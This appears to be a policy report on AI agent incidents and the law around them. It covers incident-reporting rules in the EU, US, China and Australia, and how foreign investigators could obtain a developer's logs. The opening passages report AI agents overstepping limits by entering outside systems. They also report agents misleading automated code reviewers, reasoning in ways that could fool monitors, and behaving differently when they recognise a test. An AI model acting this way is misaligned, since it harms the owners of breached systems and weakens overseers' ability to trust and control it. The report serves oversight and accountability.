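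The model's reasoning could also mislead investigators. Mythos 5 often wrote that the developer was simulated, but its reasons did not support this. For example, it treated a file intended for AI coding assistants as a sign that the developer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches the conclusion that allows it to continue. They note that after an earlier incident, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the reasoning made the actions look justified.

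Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines all nine Mythos 5 runs in which the agent exceeded the test's scope. In several of these runs, the agent tried to get past access controls or mislead automated code reviewers. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considered the worst run about as serious as an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic thought the agent strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it had tried the permitted methods first.

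Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were in a test. In AISI's experiments, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 wrote more often about possibly being in a test, and models that did so generally did not attack. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because the model recognised the simulations too often for the results to mean much.

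Both explanations could be partly right, and AISI had only some of the evidence that would help to separate them. AISI, a government body that ran the agent itself, had the transcripts, the models' full reasoning and control of the test environment. But it wrote that explaining the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did would require detailed information about the training process, which it treated as outside its investigation. That left part of the explanation to Anthropic, which has this information but also has a commercial interest in showing that its training has improved.

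### Incidents that nobody has searched for

OpenAI found the Medicare incident only when it went back through its old records, and outside investigators had no chance to find it first. METR staff investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's premises in late July and early August. According to METR (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agent had entered the Medicare portal eight days before that period began. The limits made sense for the Hugging Face incident, but they show that an outsider can have excellent access to a company's records and still see only the weeks that the company selects.

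A company can also miss an incident it is trying to find. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts this summer and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff noticed them only in August, while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth case from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

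At the October hearing in Sydney, Anthropic told parliament that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Its head of safeguards added that it would have reported any such breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The wider search makes the claim of no unauthorised access more credible than it would have been in July. But Australia cannot repeat the search, and the promise to report within days applies only after the company has found a breach.

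## Whom must AI developers tell about an incident, and how soon?

Where a reporting law exists, an AI developer usually has to tell its own regulator, and only after severe harm. The main exception is Article 73 of the EU AI Act, under which most reports go to the country where the harm happened. But that article has little or nothing to apply to before December 2027.

No law in force clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to give notice, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

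### The European Union

The AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for high-risk AI systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or mark exams. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
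- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider finds that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that still lacks some facts may send an incomplete report and follow it with a full one.

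Deployers must tell the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the European Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The guidance also limits duplicate reports. If financial, infrastructure or medical-device rules already require an equivalent report, Article 73 requires one only for breaches of fundamental rights.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, under the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But in July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys. Until then, Article 73 seems to cover no systems, so the duty to leave a system unaltered after an incident, which Mahale dates from August 2026, probably binds nobody yet. Most systems put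 on the market before the new dates will stay outside these rules unless their design changes significantly.

Under the same amendment, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then promptly inform the member state where the company or its legal representative is located.

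Suppose an American company with its legal representative in Ireland sells a recruitment system built on its own model, and the system rejects every applicant in Portugal who mentions a disability. The original Article 73 would have required the company to report this to Portugal. The amendment requires it to report to the AI Office instead, which must then inform Ireland. The new paragraph does not expressly require anyone to tell Portugal, although the Act's general rules on cooperation may lead the AI Office to do so.

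The second duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those trained with the most computing power, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance. They must report "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in days.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

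Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For high-risk systems, member states set most penalties for failing to report, but the July amendment lets the AI Office impose fines on the same scale for the systems it supervises. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it.

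### The United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

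Few incidents would qualify. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but under the law that term covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

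Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of these companies. The emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a critical safety incident similarly but gives developers 72 hours to report one to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

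There seems to be no comparable federal rule. The cyber incident reporting law that Congress passed in 2022 covers critical infrastructure organisations that suffer an attack, not developers whose agents carry one out. Federal action could weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 stands unless Congress, a court or a valid federal rule displaces it.

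### China

China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025, set the shortest deadlines of any of these rules. They apply to organisations, including AI companies, that build or run networks in China or provide services through them. Under the measures, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or their data, whether the cause is an attack, a software fault or a human mistake.

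The measures sort incidents into four grades and set deadlines for the top three. An incident reaches the lowest of those three if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators of critical infrastructure then have one hour to report, central government bodies have two, and most other organisations have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. They must submit a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

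Fines under China's Cybersecurity Law can reach 10 million yuan in the most serious cases. The regulator may be lenient towards an organisation that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly, and harsher on one that hid the incident. All these reports go to Chinese authorities, and the measures include no procedure for notifying other countries.

### Voluntary schemes

In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It lists 29 items that a report might contain, such as the type of harm, who suffered it and what the system was doing. Seven are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework. The framework sets no deadline or penalty, and it names no authority to receive reports.

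The common reporting framework is useful because it makes reports comparable. If an Australian agency and a French one each describe an incident under the same headings, they can more easily see whether one model caused both. The European Commission is trying to align reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act with the framework, so parts of it may indirectly become law.

Under the G7's Hiroshima reporting process, which the OECD also runs, companies that develop advanced AI answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. A company can explain how it handles incidents in general, but it does not have to mention any particular incident. It could therefore answer fully and accurately while a government knew nothing about an incident that affected it.

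### The rules compared

| Rule | What counts | Who tells whom | Deadline | Penalty | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (effectively from December 2027) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | Provider tells the member state where it happened, or the AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days after learning of it | Set by member states; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office is in charge | With non-EU regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement |
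| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incidents; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Model provider tells the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from lost control or stolen weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Developer tells the state emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Up to $1 million per violation | Federal government named, foreign governments not |
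| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Developer tells a state office | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No duty to tell foreign governments |
| China, incident reporting measures | Harm to networks, systems or data, above set thresholds | Network operator tells Chinese authorities | 1 to 4 hours | Up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases | No procedure |
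| OECD framework | Harm linked to an AI system | Voluntary; no fixed recipient | None | None | Designed to make reports comparable |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Company practices, not single incidents | Company tells the OECD | None for incidents | None | Answers are public |
| Australia (planned) | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, perhaps near misses | AI company tells the Australian government | "Rapidly"; no figure yet | "Significant"; no figure yet | Not settled |

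### Would any of them have required notice to Canberra?

Probably none of these laws required the developer to report the Medicare incident. The agent injured nobody and, as far as anyone has established, did not reach personal records, so the incident falls below California's threshold. New York's law was not yet in force, and China's measures did not cover an American company's agent in an Australian system.

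Article 73 would not have applied either, even if the portal had been in Portugal. The agent was an experimental system that OpenAI was testing internally, not a high-risk product on the EU market. Reading files on a statistics website is also not a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The code of practice comes closest to requiring a report, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is injured. But the AI Act generally excludes the testing of models before they reach the market. That exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so a lawyer could argue that it does not apply to an agent loose on the internet. Even if that argument succeeded, the developer would have sent its report to Brussels.

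Australia's existing law did not require OpenAI to warn Services Australia. If an incident there is an "eligible data breach", the organisation responsible must tell the people affected what happened, what information was involved and what steps it recommends, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. But that duty concerns personal information and normally falls on whoever held the data, so in this case it would have required Services Australia to warn its own users.

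OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August and wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. If a law had required OpenAI to notify the Australian government, New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed by 15 August, the code's five-day deadline by 17 August and California's 15-day deadline by 27 August. Even under the longest deadline, the warning would have been due two weeks before OpenAI sent it.

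These deadlines all start when a company discovers an incident or determines that one has occurred, so none of them would have shortened the period before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. A company that rarely searches its records can comply while telling nobody for months. Reporting laws need to be paired with a requirement to monitor for incidents, or the most careful companies will file the most reports and look the most dangerous.

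It also matters who receives the report. If California's definition had been broad enough and OpenAI had reported on 27 August, the emergency office could have told the federal government, which could have told the Australian government, but neither would have had to. Under these rules, the affected country might be the last to hear about an incident. A regulator can use a report to question the developer or demand changes to its safeguards, but only the affected country can close the portal, change the passwords or stop the server from deleting its logs.

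Aviation law avoids this problem by requiring the state where an accident occurs to directly notify the other states concerned. For AI incidents, the duty to notify would have to start with the company, because it often knows about the incident before any government does.

### Australia's plan

Australia had decided to replace voluntary AI standards with mandatory ones before it learned of the Medicare incident. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes the change and forecasts legislation in early 2027. The incident led Australia to consider reporting requirements as well.

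In November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the recommendations his government had accepted included mandatory reporting. But as Bot Mutiny quotes it, Recommendation 3 is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

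The Australian government plans a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). Notification is one of six planned obligations listed in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). Others would require companies to maintain security controls during development as well as deployment, and to allow independent assessment of their models. Covering development matters because the Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

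Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws. That will depend largely on how serious the harm must be for the laws to apply. He called the incident's direct effects "minor", so a law that covered only serious harm, as existing laws mostly do, would not cover the incident that prompted it. Recommendation 4 could help, since it asks the government to also explore ways to support reports of near misses.

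The same recommendation suggests legal protection for AI developers and others who disclose incidents, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules. Those rules restrict how the government may use information that a cyberattack victim shares voluntarily. Unlike such a victim, an AI developer may be disclosing an attack that its own system carried out.

Australia also wants other countries to use compatible rules. The terms of reference from PM&C mention Australia's engagement on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting", but don't name a forum or a treaty. Australia has reason to want this, because the leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese, so it will more often be the affected state than the developer's home state. A common standard could also spare a company from filing different forms on different deadlines in every country its agent affected.

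### Are early reports worth the risk?

Early notice helps the affected organization contain an incident. If Services Australia had heard in mid-August, it could have taken the portal offline, changed any exposed passwords and saved its server logs about four weeks sooner. Early notice also helps other governments, which may find the same agent in their own records even if the developer thinks it entered only one website.

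Companies reply that early reports are often wrong. A developer that names the wrong system may send investigators to search healthy computers while the damaged one stays online, and one that exaggerates the harm may cause panic. But waiting does not guarantee accuracy. OpenAI investigated for weeks before it wrote to Services Australia, and its later public account still contradicted the email about credentials.

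Staged reporting deals with most of this problem. The first notice only has to identify the system, the time and a person to call, and the developer can correct the rest later. Readers have to know which version they have, and act legal would expect the form to show clearly whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

Deciding whom to tell is harder when a report describes an unfixed security flaw, because each extra recipient could leak the description. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox at an agency whose portal was still open. The risk of a leak is a good reason to limit who receives the technical details, but not to withhold them from the system's owner, who is usually the only one able to fix the flaw.

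Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. In exceptional cases, the national authority that receives the warning may delay passing it to other member states. An AI reporting law could similarly require developers to notify the affected system's owner and the owner's government immediately, but allow them to wait until the flaw is repaired before telling anyone else.

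Governments could also receive more reports than they can read. OpenAI's agents carry out billions of test runs, and if a law required a report of every failed attempt to open a protected page, the serious cases would be hard to find. The EU rules let a company report similar incidents together, provided it meets the deadline for the earliest one. This would work well when a single faulty update causes the same problem in many places.

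### Should a report protect the company that makes it?

The best-known argument for separating reports from punishment comes from aviation. In December 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake there and told their company. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

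The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots did not trust the regulator, which could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA removes names from the reports before it shares the lessons. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The argument extends to AI companies, whose engineers may be as afraid as pilots to report a near miss that no outsider could detect. Disclosure carries legal risk. Sparke Helmore notes that information from a data breach notice could help someone decide whether to sue the provider for a serious invasion of privacy. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to finish its investigation before notifying anyone.

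Critics can object that the protection would shield companies instead of frightened employees. NASA's system protects a pilot who made an honest mistake, but TWA could not have used it to escape a claim by the families of passengers who died. An AI developer profits from releasing its models quickly and decides how much to spend on safeguards. If a prompt report made it immune, it could treat incidents as a penalty-free part of testing. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy firms enough.

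Protecting the report but not the facts behind it would answer part of this objection. The Australian Government's (2024) Cyber Security Act takes this approach, limiting the use in legal proceedings of information that companies have shared with the authorities. The Act also created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which examines major incidents without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. Under such rules, a court could not use OpenAI's email as evidence against the company, but a prosecutor who obtained the activity log independently could still bring a case.

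That compromise is weaker for AI than for aviation, because the company may hold nearly all the evidence, and its report could be the only sign that victims have a claim. Any protection should at least still let victims learn that the incident happened and seek the underlying records.

Australia's review does not resolve the tension between two of its recommendations. Recommendation 4 would encourage companies to disclose incidents, while Recommendation 8 suggests a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. A company that reports promptly might give prosecutors their first evidence of that offence. The two recommendations could work together if protection for companies that disclose depended on a prompt and honest report and did not cover recklessness or concealment. A developer would then have a reason to report an intrusion the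 day it found it, because it could lose the protection by waiting a month.

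## Can a foreign investigator compel an AI company to hand over evidence?

A foreign investigator can usually compel an AI company to hand over evidence only if the company has business to lose in the investigator's country, or if the investigator has a criminal case and the company's home state agrees to help. The faster criminal routes mostly cover data that a company holds for its customers. They were not designed for the records a developer makes while training and testing its own models, which Australia would need in the Medicare case.

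### Powers over a company's local business

The European Commission has the strongest power of this kind, and it does not need to suspect a crime. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for any information it needs to check whether the provider complies with the Act. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access can include the source code. The provider can be based anywhere, as long as it offers the model in the EU.

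The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, links the requests to the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that entered three outside organisations. The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

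The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers. In extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to a Commission spokesman quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A company that refuses could therefore lose a large market, so the Commission does not need to send anyone to California.

However, the Commission may use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the agent incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The case against coverage is strongest for an unreleased model like the one in the Medicare case, since the Act largely excludes testing before release. A company can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts. A country with a much smaller market could pass the same law, but it could not threaten companies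 as effectively.

Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and demand documents without a new law, but they cannot enforce a summons against someone in San Francisco. After the Medicare incident, a Senate inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Neither company planned to attend the inquiry's hearing on 1 October (The Straits Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1*, 2026). Pearlman reports that both companies appeared before a different committee five days later, although Altman declined to come and sent Kwon.

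The hearing did produce new information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email. But the company had chosen the witness, and the committee had no way to check his answers against the logs.

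A legislature in the company's home state can do more because it can enforce a subpoena. Even so, Senator Josh Hawley, whose US Senate subcommittee is examining the Hugging Face incident, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*.

### Criminal requests across borders

Police and prosecutors have other routes, all of which require a suspected offence.

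The fastest route is the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, but only EU authorities can use it. A judicial authority in one member state can send an order directly to a service provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider has 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. To get the content of communications, the authority must normally be investigating an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, but illegal access to a computer system qualifies whatever the sentence. The state that hosts the provider's representative can refuse some orders, for example to protect press freedom.

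Australia has a similar agreement with the United States, which came into force on 30 January 2024, according to the Australian Government's *Data Access Agreement* (2024). American law generally prohibits communications providers from giving the content of users' messages to a foreign government. The CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, lets the United States lift that ban for governments with which it has an agreement, so their authorities can send orders directly to American companies.

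The US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement Between the Governments of the U.S. and Australia* limits orders made under it to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Each order must identify a specific account, person or device. An Australian order may not intentionally target an American citizen, an American company or anyone located in the United States. A provider that thinks an Australian order breaks the agreement can object, first to the Australian authorities and then to the American ones, who can decide that the agreement does not apply to the order.

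The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, is most useful at the start of a case. Australia and the United States are both parties. One party can use round-the-clock contact points to urgently ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while the requesting party prepares a formal request. The Convention also lets police obtain data stored in another party's territory if the person with authority to disclose it voluntarily agrees.

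A second protocol to the Convention would let authorities ask foreign providers directly for subscriber information, such as a customer's name and address, and would speed up requests for traffic data. It opened for signature in May 2022 and needed five ratifications to take effect. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, but other states were slow to do so.

Mutual legal assistance is the traditional method and usually the slowest. The police ask their own government to send a request to the other government, whose prosecutors then ask a local court for a subpoena or a warrant. That government may refuse if helping would harm its security or other essential interests, and the company can contest the court order. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about 10 months on average to answer such requests.

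The United Nations convention against cybercrime would extend similar cooperation to countries that have no treaty with each other. It covers the offences it lists, including illegal access, and electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. In its first months, it was far from reaching forty. The United States did not sign at the opening ceremony.

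| Route | Offence needed | Data covered | Who may refuse or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act request | None | Information needed to check compliance | The company, at the risk of a fine that it can challenge in court |
| Parliamentary summons | None | Whatever the committee demands | A witness abroad, usually without penalty |
| e-Evidence order | At least three years for most content, with exceptions such as illegal access | Data from services offered in the EU | The state of the provider's representative; the provider can object |
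| Australia–US CLOUD Act order | At least three years | Users' communications and stored data | US authorities, after the provider objects |
| Budapest preservation request | Any offence with electronic evidence | Any stored computer data | The requested state, on limited grounds |
| Budapest second protocol | Any offence under investigation | Subscriber and traffic data | The provider or its state, depending on the procedure |
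| Mutual legal assistance | Usually any offence, though some states require it to be a crime in both countries | Any evidence a local court can order | The requested government or its courts |
| UN convention | Listed offences, or at least four years | Electronic evidence | The requested state |

### Do these routes reach a developer's own logs?

The US Department of Justice's *United States and Australia Enter CLOUD Act Agreement* describes the agreement's purpose as faster access to data from "communications service providers". The definitions accordingly cover data only if a company holds it as a business that lets the public communicate or that stores or processes data for others. Stored files are covered if the company stores or processes them "for a user".

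Suppose a Belgian customer uses an American company's AI agent to hack a hospital in Sydney. If the suspected offence is serious enough, the Australian police have a good chance of getting the agent's log, because the company processed it for a user, their order can name the customer's account, and the customer is not American.

If the company's own researchers were running the agent in a training exercise, the order would be much less likely to succeed. The log probably was not made for a "user" in the ordinary sense. The company was not acting as a public communications provider when it tested its model, although Australian lawyers could argue that the agent's requests to the hospital were electronic communications and that the agreement covers records of those. The order would also have to target an American company, which the agreement forbids.

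The location of the files could help meet the definition but not the targeting rule. If the developer keeps its logs with an American cloud company, the developer is a user, and the logs are data stored for it. The targeting rule would still block an order to the cloud company if the developer is American. An order could succeed if the developer is Canadian and has no presence in the United States, provided the cloud company can read the files. Australia could therefore find it easier to get logs from an American cloud company when the developer is Canadian than when it is American.

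The EU's e-Evidence orders have a similar gap. They cover only data connected with services offered in the EU, which excludes data from a private training run. The second Budapest protocol would not help either, because investigators would use it to identify a customer and a private training run has no customers.

Mutual legal assistance is the slowest criminal route, but it is the most likely to reach a developer's internal logs because it relies on the ordinary powers of a court in the host state. An American court can order an American company to produce its training records, evaluation results and staff emails if they are relevant to the case. A preservation request under the Budapest Convention can cover the same material. The Commission can also ask for internal evaluation records, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to document their testing.

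### Investigators without a criminal case

A safety investigator may not be able to use any of the criminal routes. If engineers made a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no offence, even though other companies urgently need to learn from it.

The police could not simply send a CLOUD Act order on the safety investigator's behalf, because the US Department of Justice text requires each order to seek information about a serious crime. Evidence that police obtain for a criminal case might not reach the safety investigator, because mutual assistance treaties often let the sending state limit how it is used.

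American law has one route that doesn't require a crime. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a proceeding before a foreign tribunal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the tribunal must be a governmental or intergovernmental body that decides disputes, so a safety board that only explains accidents and makes recommendations would probably not qualify.

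If an investigator has to wait for a criminal case, engineers may also stop talking, a problem Annex 13 is meant to avoid in aviation.

The remaining option is to ask the company. American law restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages but gives much less protection to its own test logs, so the provider can often share those logs voluntarily. OpenAI offered to do so in its first email to Services Australia. Voluntary disclosure can be much faster than a court order, but the company decides what to share and can stop cooperating when the questions become awkward.

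### Why states and companies refuse

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law prohibits organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The maximum fine is 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and in serious cases the authorities can close the business. The article does not mention safety investigators, but a Chinese AI company would be unwise to assume that giving them data is exempt, since other laws also restrict exports of important data and state secrets.

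The official reasoning appears in the same article, which requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A foreign government therefore has to ask the Chinese government and cannot pressure a company directly. This is a reasonable objection to unilateral orders, and the general rule against enforcement on foreign territory rests on much the same idea. The objection is less persuasive when the Chinese government insists on approving each request but does not respond to requests.

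Other countries have their own blocking statutes, laws that stop people from giving evidence to foreign authorities outside official channels. A French law of 1968 makes it a crime to disclose economic, industrial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, except through treaties. The EU's data protection law recognises a foreign order to transfer personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, although the company may find another legal ground for the transfer. The American ban on disclosing users' messages similarly restricts what companies can give foreign police.

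Because of these laws, a company may have to choose which country's law to break. In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled that the French statute did not prevent an American court from ordering French companies to produce evidence.

Companies give reasons of their own:

- **Trade secrets.** A log can reveal how a developer trains and tests its models. This is a reason to limit who reads the log, but investigators can often work under a confidentiality order or at the company's offices.
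- **Privacy.** Customer logs can contain medical questions or business plans, and one agent's log may include data about thousands of unconnected people. The objection has less force for an internal test, which may contain no customer data at all, though an agent could have collected personal data from the systems it entered.
- **Legal privilege.** Companies often ask lawyers to direct an investigation so that its report stays confidential. After a 2019 data breach at the American bank Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway. In any case, privilege generally protects legal advice and preparation for a lawsuit, not the underlying log.
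- **Security.** The log of a successful intrusion may contain instructions for repeating it, which is a reason to restrict who reads it but not to keep it from the affected system's owner.

National security claims are harder for outsiders to assess. A government may fear that an advanced model's records would help a rival build one, or would reveal weaknesses in systems that its own military uses. It may also want to protect an important company from embarrassment. A foreign investigator usually cannot tell these motives apart, because the government would have to disclose the sensitive material to prove its claim.

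### A request from Canberra

Suppose police in Canberra want the complete activity log of the agent that entered the Medicare portal, and OpenAI holds the log in California. Prime Minister Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

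The police could start by asking OpenAI, which has promised to work with Australia, for the log. The company might send the whole log within days, or it might send only extracts, and the police would then struggle to tell whether anything important was missing. If OpenAI refused, a parliamentary committee could demand the log, but it could not punish executives who stayed in California.

Next, the police could use the Budapest Convention's contact points to have the log preserved. This is one of the more promising steps, because the request can cover internal records and does not require proof of guilt. The request would fail if the company had already deleted the log, and even if it succeeded, it would not let the police read the log.

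A CLOUD Act order would probably fail, partly because the agreement requires an offence with a maximum penalty of at least three years in prison. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie gives unauthorised access to restricted data as an example of a relevant offence, but its maximum penalty is two years, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Commonwealth Computer Offences*. Unauthorised modification of data carries up to ten years, but the prosecution would have to show recklessness about impairing data or access to it, and the agent's small test file may not have impaired anything. Even if the police found a serious enough offence, the log would still belong to an American company that was testing its own model.

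Europe's powers would not help much either. Australian police cannot issue e-Evidence orders. The Australian government could ask the European Commission to share what it learns from OpenAI, but the Commission can request information only to enforce the AI Act and would need a confidentiality arrangement with the Australian regulator before sharing it. The second Budapest protocol would at most let police identify a customer, and the UN convention would help only if it were in force for both countries.

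The remaining option is mutual legal assistance, which the two-year maximum would probably not rule out, but the police would still need a plausible offence. According to Holman Webb's *Unauthorised Accessing of Data is Not Just a Breach of Civil Rights*, the suspect must have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised. Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind" because an agent cannot legally hold intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company did. Australian law can sometimes attribute intent to a company whose culture tolerated an offence, but the evidence of that culture would also be in California. OpenAI's lawyers could also argue that the data were not restricted, if the portal did direct every visitor to an open entry point.

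The police can send the request before they settle these questions, since the log might help answer them. But they must give the American authorities enough facts to justify a court order. The US government could then refuse on security grounds, or OpenAI could ask the court to narrow the order to protect its trade secrets.

If nobody objected, a request sent in October 2026 would produce the log in about August 2027, based on the average time in the 2013 estimate. The police could then use it in their case, but Australian officials trying to prevent another incident might still need American permission to read it.

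## Would an aviation-style agreement for AI work if a state refused to cooperate?

An aviation-style agreement for AI would probably work if a company refused to cooperate, but not if a determined government did. A government that joins can pass a law requiring its companies to preserve their logs and hand them over. If that government later refuses to cooperate, other states have little more than the weak remedies available when a state obstructs an air crash investigation, unless someone has already stored copies of the evidence outside its control.

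### Proposals for investigating AI incidents

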